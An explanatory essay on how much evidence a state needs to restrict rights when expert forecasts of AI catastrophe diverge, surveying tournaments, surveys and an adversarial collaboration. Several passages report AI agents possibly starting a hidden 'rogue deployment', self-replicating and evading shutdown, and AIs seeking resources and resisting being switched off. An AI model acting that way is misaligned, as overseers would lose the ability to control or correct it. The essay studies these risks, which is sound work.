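# Evidential standards for overriding rights when expert estimates of catastrophe disagree

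## What does it mean to override a right on uncertain evidence?

Overriding a right means acting against a right that still holds, on the grounds that something more important is at stake. Governments do this, or come close to it, when they confine sick people or evacuate a valley below a weakening dam. In such cases, people usually agree on roughly how large the danger is and argue about what it justifies. With advanced artificial intelligence (AI), they also disagree about the size of the danger.

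Suppose a state wants to prevent a catastrophe by forbidding the publication of certain AI research, which restricts free expression, and by inspecting private computers for forbidden work, which restricts privacy. Forecasting studies define a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive. Some experts put the chance of one near half a percent, while others who have read much the same research put it at ten percent or more. The state must decide whether to act before anyone can show who is right. How much proof does it need before it may restrict these rights, and how much does it have when its advisers' estimates differ twentyfold?

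### Rights, and three ways of acting against them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* defines rights roughly as entitlements to do or not do certain things, or to be or not be in certain states, including entitlements that other people act or refrain. The prospect of doing good is normally a reason to act, but rights, unlike ordinary reasons, constrain the pursuit of good results. For example, a hospital may not take a kidney from an unwilling man because another patient would gain more from it than he would lose. *Two Conceptions of Rights* (Brink 2023) cites two well-known statements of this idea. Robert Nozick described rights as side-constraints on the promotion of valuable goals, and Ronald Dworkin as trumps over majority preference and collective goals.

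A constraint against violating a right can be absolute or moderate. If it is absolute, violating the right is wrong however much harm the violation would prevent. If it is moderate, the violation is permissible when it would prevent enough harm, a position philosophers often call threshold deontology. In Brink's example, a surgeon may not kill one patient to save two, although a moderate view could allow killing one innocent person to save a very large number. The quality of a catastrophe forecast hardly matters to someone who holds a right to be absolute, because no forecast could justify violating it. A moderate has to care about the forecast, because somebody must establish that enough is at stake.

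Brink also distinguishes two senses of "right". In the contributory sense, a right is an especially weighty consideration that usually prevails but is sometimes outweighed. In the resultant sense, a right is the verdict reached after weighing everything, so nothing is left to override it. A right can therefore be overridden only in the contributory sense. If a man was justifiably quarantined, a speaker using the resultant sense will say that he had no right to leave his house, while a speaker using the contributory sense will say that he had the right but that his neighbours' safety outweighed it. Both speakers face the same problem of evidence, because both need to know how dangerous the man was.

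Lawyers also use the terms limitation and derogation, which come from human rights treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A quarantine order can illustrate both.

A limitation is a restriction that a treaty or constitution allows in ordinary times, if it is necessary and proportionate. For example, a health officer, acting under a standing public health law, orders a woman who shared a house with a measles patient to stay home for three weeks. She can challenge the order in court, and nobody has declared an emergency.

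A derogation is a declared, temporary suspension of some treaty rights in a public emergency. For example, if an unknown disease spreads through a country, the government might proclaim an emergency, notify the other parties to the treaty and suspend freedom of movement for everyone until the danger passes. The United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), a guide to interpreting the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, reserve derogation for actual or imminent dangers that ordinary limitations on rights cannot address. Some rights, including freedom from torture and slavery, remain in force even during an emergency.

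Overriding a right, unlike limitation and derogation, is a moral notion and needs no legal form. Suppose a ship's doctor, days from port, confines a passenger with signs of plague to his cabin, though no statute authorizes her to. If she is justified, she has overridden his right to move about freely. An act can fall under both moral and legal categories, so the measles order may be a lawful limitation and also override the woman's moral right. But a government can follow every legal step for a derogation and still wrong the people it confines.

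### Burden, standard and threshold

Courts have decided cases under doubt for centuries, and much of their vocabulary also applies to governments. Ross points out in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that a judge cannot end a case with a "maybe". The accused either goes to prison or goes free, so legal systems need rules for what happens when the evidence is mixed.

The burden of proof determines who must supply the proof and who loses without it. In a criminal trial, the prosecution carries it. According to the United Nations guide, a state carries it when it limits or derogates from rights under the Covenant. The burden matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. If neither the government nor its critics can show how dangerous a technology is, the side with the burden loses, even though nobody has shown that side to be wrong.

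A standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be before someone may act on it. Criminal courts in many countries convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts generally require that a claim be more likely true than not. Police in the United Kingdom need only reasonable grounds for suspicion to stop and search someone. *The Legal Concept of Evidence*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a common but contested interpretation of the courtroom standards as probabilities, with a threshold of anything above 0.5 in a civil case and perhaps 0.9 or 0.95 in a criminal one, though courts have declined to name a figure. Under a stricter criminal standard, courts convict fewer innocent people but acquit more guilty ones. A stricter standard for emergency powers would likewise spare people some pointless restrictions but leave some real dangers unchecked.

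A decision threshold is the probability above which acting has a better expected result than not acting. It depends on how harmful it would be to act needlessly and how harmful it would be to fail to act when action was needed, and it can be far below any courtroom standard of proof. Someone may sensibly carry an umbrella at a twenty percent chance of rain, though she could not claim to have proved that it will rain. In 1968 the legal scholar John Kaplan proposed deriving the standard of proof from the harms of the two mistakes, which would make it a decision threshold. The standard would then vary with the stakes of each case, whereas the law, at least officially, holds all criminal trials to one fixed standard.

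People arguing about catastrophic risk often talk past each other because some have a decision threshold in mind and others a standard of proof. One person says that a five percent chance of disaster is enough to act on, and another replies that nobody has proved anything. They may both be right, but they still have to settle whether the threshold or the standard of proof should govern when acting would override a right.

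### How probable, and how well supported

Evidence has a balance, which is the way it points, and a weight, which is how much of it there is. If a coin has landed heads in five hundred of a thousand tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is one half. One half is also the natural figure for a coin that nobody has ever tossed or knows anything about, since there is no reason to favour either side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses a pair of coins like this to distinguish balance from weight.

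The difference shows in how much one more toss changes the probability of heads. Suppose an observer began by treating every possible bias of each coin as equally likely, and both coins now land heads. For the untested coin, her probability of another head rises from 1/2 to 2/3. For the coin already tossed a thousand times, it rises only from 0.5 to about 0.5005. In his classic 1921 account of weight, the economist John Maynard Keynes held that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but always adds to the weight.

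A single probability cannot show how much evidence lies behind it, so some philosophers and statisticians use imprecise probabilities, which are ranges or sets of probabilities for cases where the evidence supports no single figure. The well-tested coin gets exactly 0.5, while the untested coin gets everything from 0 to 1. The width of a range is not a reliable measure of how little evidence there is, because conflicting evidence can also make the range wide. If one reliable witness reports that a coin favours heads and an equally reliable witness reports that it favours tails, the range is wide although there is evidence on both sides. Similarly, experts' estimates may lie far apart because the experts have very little evidence or because they have a lot and it points in different directions, and an onlooker cannot tell which from the spread alone.

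The weight of evidence also raises a puzzle in law. A thousand people watch a rodeo for which the organiser issued only 499 tickets. He picks one spectator and sues him for gate-crashing, with no other evidence. The probability that this man did not pay is 0.501, which meets the civil standard of proof if that standard is simply a probability above one half. Yet a judgment against him seems plainly unjust. One explanation, noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on legal evidence, is that the evidence has too little weight, whatever the probability. Evidence can also have great weight when the probability of guilt is low, as when a prosecutor gathers a lot of evidence against a defendant who turns out to have an unshakeable alibi.

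Requiring a state to "prove the danger" can mean requiring proof that the harm will happen, or proof that there is a risk of a certain size. Consider a revolver with one bullet in six chambers. After a spin, the chance that it fires is one in six, well short of "more likely than not". But a witness who watched the loading can prove beyond reasonable doubt that the chance *is* one in six, and few people would want to wait for better evidence before taking the gun away. If the state has to prove only the risk, a low probability need not be an obstacle, but the weight of the evidence for that probability can be. The question for any estimate of AI catastrophe is then whether the evidence behind it is more like the evidence about the loaded revolver or about the untested coin.

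### What a defender of the restriction must show

Anyone who defends restricting a right must show that the danger is real, that the restriction would reduce it, and that nothing milder would do. The United Nations guide contains all three requirements in some form. A limitation must respond to a pressing public or social need. Health measures must aim specifically at preventing disease or injury, or at caring for the sick and injured. The state may use no more restrictive means than its purpose requires. There is also a test of proportionality, whether the gain is worth the loss of liberty, but that is more a judgement of value than of evidence.

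In the measles case, the officer must have good reason to think the woman was exposed and could fall ill. He must also have reason to think confining her would help, which is doubtful if the virus is already widespread in the town. A blood test might show within a day or two that she is immune, and then three weeks at home would be excessive.

Public argument about AI is mostly about the danger itself, on which expert estimates differ twentyfold. The effect of the proposed measure and the milder alternatives get less attention, but they are also uncertain. A ban on publishing certain research might slow dangerous work, but it might also move that work abroad or into secret laboratories, or deprive safety researchers of information they need. Compulsory testing before release might achieve most of what a ban would, or hardly any of it.

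Advisers who disagree about the chance of a catastrophe can still agree on how much a ban would reduce it. Suppose one adviser puts the chance at 10% and thinks the ban would remove a twentieth of it, while another puts it at 0.5% and thinks the ban would remove all of it. Both expect the ban to lower the chance by half a percentage point. If a milder rule would achieve nine-tenths of that reduction, the ban's advantage over the milder rule is only the remaining tenth, or 0.05 of a percentage point.

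Doubts about the separate parts of a case also compound. Legal theorists discuss a negligence claim in which the plaintiff must prove both that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. If these have independent probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, each meets the civil standard of more likely than not, but the probability that both are true is 0.42. With three independent parts, each at 0.7, the probability that all are true is about 0.34. A government could therefore show that every part of its case is more likely than not, even though the case as a whole is more likely wrong than right. Requiring the whole case to meet a single threshold is also awkward, because the more parts a case has, the more strongly the government must prove each one.

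### Evidence about the danger and evidence about the judges

Philosophers use a story about a pilot to illustrate the kind of evidence that expert disagreement provides. Aisha is flying a small, unpressurised plane and works out from her gauges and charts that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that she is high enough to be at serious risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving the sufferer feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time. Her gauges and charts are first-order evidence, because they bear directly on whether she has enough fuel. Her altitude is higher-order evidence, because it bears only on how well she has judged the gauges and charts.

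The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, which tells Aisha's story, lists disagreement as another source of the same kind of doubt. If someone equally informed and thoughtful draws a different conclusion from the same evidence, that is arguably a reason to suspect a mistake in one's own reasoning. Philosophers dispute whether Aisha should become less sure of her fuel and what equals who disagree should do. In the case of AI, the first-order evidence includes how models behave in safety tests, how quickly their abilities grow and how well developers can control them. Learning that a respected colleague has read the same test results and reached a figure one-twentieth of one's own is higher-order evidence.

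The people who make these forecasts are mainly domain experts and superforecasters. Domain experts study or work on the risk in question, such as AI safety researchers for AI risk or epidemiologists for pandemics. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts on subjects such as elections, prices and wars. Domain experts usually know more of the first-order evidence. A superforecaster's record is higher-order evidence for trusting their judgment, but it comes from questions that were resolved within months or a few years, while a forecast of catastrophe may cover decades.

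## How far apart are the forecasts of AI catastrophe?

In the summer of 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease answered the same questions about the chance of global disaster in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months and four stages, they worked in teams to refine their own forecasts and written reasons. Some of the 59 questions were about the next year or two, and others were about the year 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

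Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so on the long-range questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would answer, a method known as reciprocal scoring. They also offered prizes for giving persuasive reasons for their forecasts. Reciprocal scoring rests on the idea that a careful person's best guess at what other careful people will conclude should be close to what the evidence supports. But it may also reward skill at sensing the consensus. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results as organiser, reports that the people who did best at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of every risk.

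Forecasters in the tournament gave separate estimates for catastrophe (more than 10% of people dead within five years) and extinction (fewer than 5,000 left alive). The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For an AI catastrophe by 2100, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. The experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction and a little under six times for catastrophe.

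The twentyfold gap that people often cite, half a percent against ten percent, seems to compare rounded estimates of two different events, the superforecasters' for extinction and the experts' for catastrophe. The unrounded estimates are 0.38% and 12%, which differ by a factor of about 32. Part of that gap comes from the change of event, since superforecasters themselves thought catastrophe 5.6 times as likely as extinction. The rest comes from the change of group, since the experts' estimate for catastrophe was 5.6 times the superforecasters'. The typical members of these two groups did not differ twentyfold about the same event, though two individual advisers easily can.

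The ratio between the two groups' estimates was larger for extinction than for catastrophe, but the difference in percentage points was larger for catastrophe (9.9, against 2.6 for extinction). The difference is more useful to someone asking how much risk a restriction could remove.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI, in percentage points, and least about nuclear war. Counting every cause, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Both groups thought an AI disaster by 2030 was very unlikely. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by then at 0.01%, and AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.02%.

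### What AI researchers answered in 2023

The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A year later, in October 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. They knew the technology well, but most had no special practice in forecasting. They also spent far less time on their answers than the tournament's participants did.

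Each respondent saw one of three questions about the worst outcomes. One was about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Another added the words "within the next 100 years", and the median was again 5%, with a mean of 14.4%. The third was about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI systems, and the median was 10%, with a mean of 19.4%. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

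These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI systems is only one way AI advances might end or disempower humanity, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the median estimate was higher among people who saw the narrower question. Describing a particular route to disaster seems to have made the disaster more believable.

The means are so far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If five people answer 1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%, their median is 5% but their mean is 15.4%. A campaigner can quote the mean and a sceptic the median, and both will be quoting the survey correctly. To decide which figure to use, if either, a government has to decide how to combine opinions.

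"Disempowerment" also makes the outcome broader than extinction. If AI systems permanently took over all important decisions while everyone lived on in comfort, some respondents would count that as disempowerment, but it would not count as extinction in the tournament. The researchers' 5% and the tournament experts' 3% are therefore estimates of different outcomes, even though the figures are close.

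### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the nearest thing to a successor to the tournament. It puts new questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public in successive waves. The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and used the tournament's definition of catastrophe. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

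The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also gives the panel's estimates for two imagined futures. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert's estimate in the slow future was 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid future it was 1%, 5% and 10%. The estimate for 2100 is therefore five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress, a difference nearly as large as the one between experts and superforecasters in 2022.

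The tournament's AI experts gave a probability of 12% for the same event, while the panel's experts give 5%. The lower figure may reflect who answered rather than experts becoming less worried, since the two groups are different people recruited in different ways.

The institute's summary of the wave gives superforecasters' medians for smaller harms but not for catastrophe, so it cannot show whether the old gap has closed. For the smaller harms, superforecasters gave higher estimates than experts, reversing the old order. The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 70%, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the general public. Superforecasters evidently don't give low probabilities to every alarming outcome.

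In September 2026 the institute also began publishing forecasts made by AI models. The median forecast from four leading models was a 0.47% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2100 figure is more than double the expert panel's. The models also disagreed with each other, with forecasts for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. One AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark that July, which is some reason to take the numbers seriously. However, the models learned from human writing, so their forecasts are hardly independent of human opinion.

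People who work on existential risk give much higher figures. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of leaders in the field, surveyed attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25% and the mean was 34%. The question did not mention AI, so extinction caused by nuclear war would count. Respondents also understood "disempowerment" in different ways. One put the probability of extinction below 10% but considered permanent disempowerment a significant possibility, and added that such a future need not be bad.

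A milder definition of catastrophe can raise the estimates just as much. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts see one another's anonymous reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. The panel gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

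But "catastrophic" in that study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparably serious damage to something like democracy or privacy. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, so five such years would reach the financial threshold. The Delphi panel's 21.5% and the other panel's 0.3% both concern roughly the period to 2030, and the seventyfold difference between them does not necessarily reflect any disagreement. The Delphi figures are also means, which a few high answers can pull up.

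The table sets the main results side by side. Only rows with the same outcome and the same horizon are directly comparable.

| Study | Date | Outcome | Group | Number | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues | 2022 | AI extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | 80 | 0.38% |
| Karger and colleagues | 2022 | AI extinction by 2100 | AI experts | 29 | 3% |
| Karger and colleagues | 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters | 80 | 2.13% |
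| Karger and colleagues | 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI experts | 29 | 12% |
| Grace and colleagues | Oct 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, no date | AI researchers | 1,321 | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues | Oct 2023 | The same, within 100 years | AI researchers | 655 | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues | Oct 2023 | The same, through loss of control, no date | AI researchers | 661 | 10% |
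| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, $100bn in losses or similar, from dangerous AI capabilities, within five years | AI experts | 272 in panel | 21.5% (mean) |
| Summit on Existential Security survey | Feb 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | AI safety and existential risk leaders | 59 | 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Panel experts | Not stated | 5% |
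| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | The same, if AI progress is slow | Panel experts | Not stated | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | Panel experts | Not stated | 10% |

Definitions tend to get lost when forecasts are reported to the public. The Delphi panel's figure of roughly 20% was a probability, but International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) carried a headline that treated it as the share of scientists, one in five, who think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) objected that no data supported the number, but restated it as a chance of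 destruction by 2030, about six years too early.

### Differences within each group

The two medians differ eightfold, but estimates within each group vary much more. Excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of the tournament's superforecasters and domain experts gave estimates of AI extinction by 2100 that ranged from about one in a million to 37%. Most of the AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty.

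Half of the superforecasters put the chance of extinction below 0.38%, and on an ordinary chart their answers form a single clump next to zero. Within that clump, some people thought extinction was thousands of times more likely than others did. How much this matters is debatable. Someone who says one in ten thousand and someone who says one in ten million would probably give a government similar advice about this risk, whereas people who say 3% and 30% might give very different advice.

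Other forecasts are also widely spread. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to the main extinction question was 5%, but the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. One in ten respondents put at least a 25% chance on an extremely bad long-run outcome. Safety leaders' estimates in 2026 ranged from 5% to 95%, with half between 14% and 50%. Well-known individuals differ even more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who regards it as effectively zero.

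Forecasters disagree with one another and are also unsure of their own answers. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between forecasters and each forecaster's own uncertainty each accounted for roughly half of the total variation across all the questions in the panel's early waves. If that also holds for catastrophe, about half of the uncertainty would remain even if the panel reached complete agreement.

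### Who answers, and how the question is put

The groups' forecasts differ partly because of how their members were selected. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Members of that movement often regard AI as one of the gravest threats. Experts also dropped out much more often (51%, against 19% of superforecasters), and the ones who stayed may have been those who found the subject most pressing. Selection is even more obvious at a summit on existential risk, because people who think the danger is negligible are unlikely to make a career of studying it.

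The survey of AI researchers is less exposed to this problem, because Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach from the six venues and kept the invitation vague about the topic. Only 15% replied, but Grace and colleagues checked for differences between those who replied and those who did not, and found none large enough to change the results much.

A public lecture at Harvard in March 2026 shows how far selection can move a median. The speaker was Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's answers to a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 people who completed both questionnaires was around 50%, ten times the AI researchers' figure. These people had chosen to attend a talk about Soares's book. They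 were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and the lowest answer option, "under 5%", covered both a 4% risk and a one-in-a-million risk.

After about an hour of talk and discussion, the median had risen to around 70%. Of the fifteen people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten experts are too few to prove much, but the newcomers' answers clearly depended on whom they had just heard.

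Anchoring is a subtler influence. People asked for a number they have never had to think about tend to start from one already in front of them and adjust too little. The tournament's background notes on AI listed seven earlier forecasts or surveys, four of which gave 5%. The experts' median for extinction was 3%. The similarity may be a coincidence, or the earlier figures may have been sensible. It is also unclear whether an anchor would have raised or lowered the estimates. One participant, whose own estimate was 22%, suspected that his colleagues had treated philosopher Toby Ord's 10% as the highest respectable estimate and had been reluctant to exceed it.

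The way a question is asked can greatly change the forecast. The tournament's organisers asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median was 5%. When a similar group answered in odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, the median was about one in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of about 750,000. Someone who means "possible, but very unlikely" may write one in a million when asked for odds but 1% when asked for a percentage, because smaller percentages look strange. As the second version changed both the scale and the examples, the experiment cannot show which caused the difference.

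It would be rash to assume an effect of that size among experts, many of whom had settled opinions before anyone asked them. Grace and colleagues expect that training with numbers gives some protection. They also note that the respondents who had thought most about AI risk gave higher figures, which makes it unlikely that a few examples of rare events would have lowered those figures drastically. But wording did affect their respondents' answers. They gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about every occupation, which is close to the same question, they gave even odds by 2116.

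## Why do the forecasters disagree, and does anyone's record settle it?

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to find out why. It used a method called adversarial collaboration, in which opponents describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Eleven were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

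Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, the population stayed below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year. This definition is much narrower than the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. The median forecast was initially 25% among the concerned participants and 0.10% among the sceptics. Eight weeks later, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

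The organisers chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't show how far apart experts are in general. The project is more useful as a test of whether long discussion can close such a gap. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues considered four explanations for why discussion did so little to close it. The two sides might have misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or disagreed about how to reason about the future.

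### Whether they understood each other

Ignorance of the arguments was probably not the main reason the two groups disagreed. Some readers of the 2022 results had suspected that the superforecasters never properly encountered the arguments for AI risk, but this time the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They talked in pairs on about 35 moderated video calls, and most of the sceptics also questioned outside experts on AI risk. At the end, everyone listed the other side's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the arguments that side gave. The sceptics could explain why an AI with almost any goal might seek resources and resist being switched off, and the concerned group could explain why killing every human being would be very hard. A few people still felt misunderstood.

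Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six gave a reason that had little to do with the debate: politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who was correcting a typing error.

Scientists in other fields are also slow to change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of researchers who had taken part in such collaborations, found that about 34% reported a change of belief and 24% reported none. Most of the rest said it was complicated. So the stubbornness of the AI forecasters does not show that their subject is unusually hard to discuss.

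### Cruxes for 2030

If the two sides expected different events in the next few years, those events would eventually show who was right. The participants therefore looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved soon and whose answers would change their long-term estimates. For each candidate, they forecast how likely the event was and how likely they would consider existential catastrophe if the event happened.

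The best crux they found was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar body would conclude that the most advanced AI models could plan their own replication, acquire the resources for it and avoid being shut down "in the wild". METR is an organisation that tests whether advanced AI models could be dangerous. The median sceptic gave such a conclusion a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

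Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with one typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, the concerned participant would rise to 30.5% while the sceptic barely moved, widening the gap between them from about 23 percentage points to 30. If METR had not found them by 2030, the concerned participant would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19 points. Both thought the second outcome more likely, so on average they could expect learning the answer to narrow the gap by about one point, or roughly 5%.

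METR has since examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), such agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of them would keep working on their own without anyone knowing, and they plausibly had a motive to do it. This finding does not resolve the crux, which stays open until the end of 2030, because starting such a deployment inside a company is easier than surviving outside it while people try to shut it down.

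Still, it makes the sceptics' 1% look too low. It also makes the reassuring answer less likely in 2030, and only that answer would have narrowed the gap in percentage points. If the answer is yes, the median sceptic expected to move to 1%, ten times the starting figure but still far below the concerned group's estimate.

No crux could have been expected to move the sceptics much. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a one in ten chance that they will later put it at 1%, because a one in ten chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%. More generally, if two people knew of a question whose answer would probably bring their estimates together, their estimates would already be closer.

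For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most if the median superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose to 5% or more. The concerned group would learn most if at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) halved their estimates, but the median sceptic would not react to that at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants treated a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. That is reasonable, but the two groups trusted different colleagues.

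Some striking events would barely change the forecasters' estimates of catastrophe. One question asked whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or an unsolved problem from Hilbert's list or the Millennium Prize list. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. That seems to settle the question. Yet by the forecasters' own 2023 predictions, a solution would put the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe at 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the median concerned participant's at 20%, slightly lower than without a solution.

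All these conditional estimates are fragile. Participants had only ten minutes for most of them. The concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe, supposing AI had caused two escalating disasters, was 37% after ten minutes on the question and 17% after about an hour. There were also too few participants to rank many of the cruxes reliably.

### Different expectations for the next thousand years

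Both groups thought AI would probably surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with the sceptics putting the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. They disagreed much more about what would follow. The median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

The sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks that only humans could do, slow progress in robotics and slow adoption of AI by businesses. They agreed that a powerful AI might want to harm people but doubted it would, because they saw dangerous goals as a small part of a very large range of possible ones. The concerned group thought many ordinary goals would give an AI reason to take resources that humans need. The median concerned participant put the chance of AI deliberately causing extinction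 by 2100 at 12%, and the median sceptic at 0.02%.

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. Besides extinction, the set included AI halving the human population and average well-being falling below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Period | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
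| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.)

The concerned group expected the danger within a lifetime, while the sceptics spread it over centuries. This matters to a government considering restricting rights now, because a danger that probably lies beyond 2100 leaves more time to try milder measures. Nobody has a record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, and the two groups also agree less than the figures of 40% and 30% suggest. The median sceptic gave a 70% chance of avoiding all these outcomes, which was higher than the figure given by at least three-quarters of the concerned group.

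Many of the sceptics found even their own low estimates alarming. One saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity, because both were "too damn high".

### Different ways of reasoning

Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for a very long time, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived.

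One concerned participant said the two sides differ in whether they assume success or failure by default. A sceptic lists everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are five steps, each with a 30% chance, the chance that all of them happen is about 0.24%. A worried forecaster lists everything that must go right for humanity to survive. If there are four conditions, each with a 90% chance, the chance that at least one fails is about 34%. None of these individual probabilities is outlandish, but the results differ by a factor of 140 because each person treated a different outcome as normal, and no test of an AI model can show which list forecasters should start from.

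The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight because they thought past cases were a poor guide to something unprecedented.

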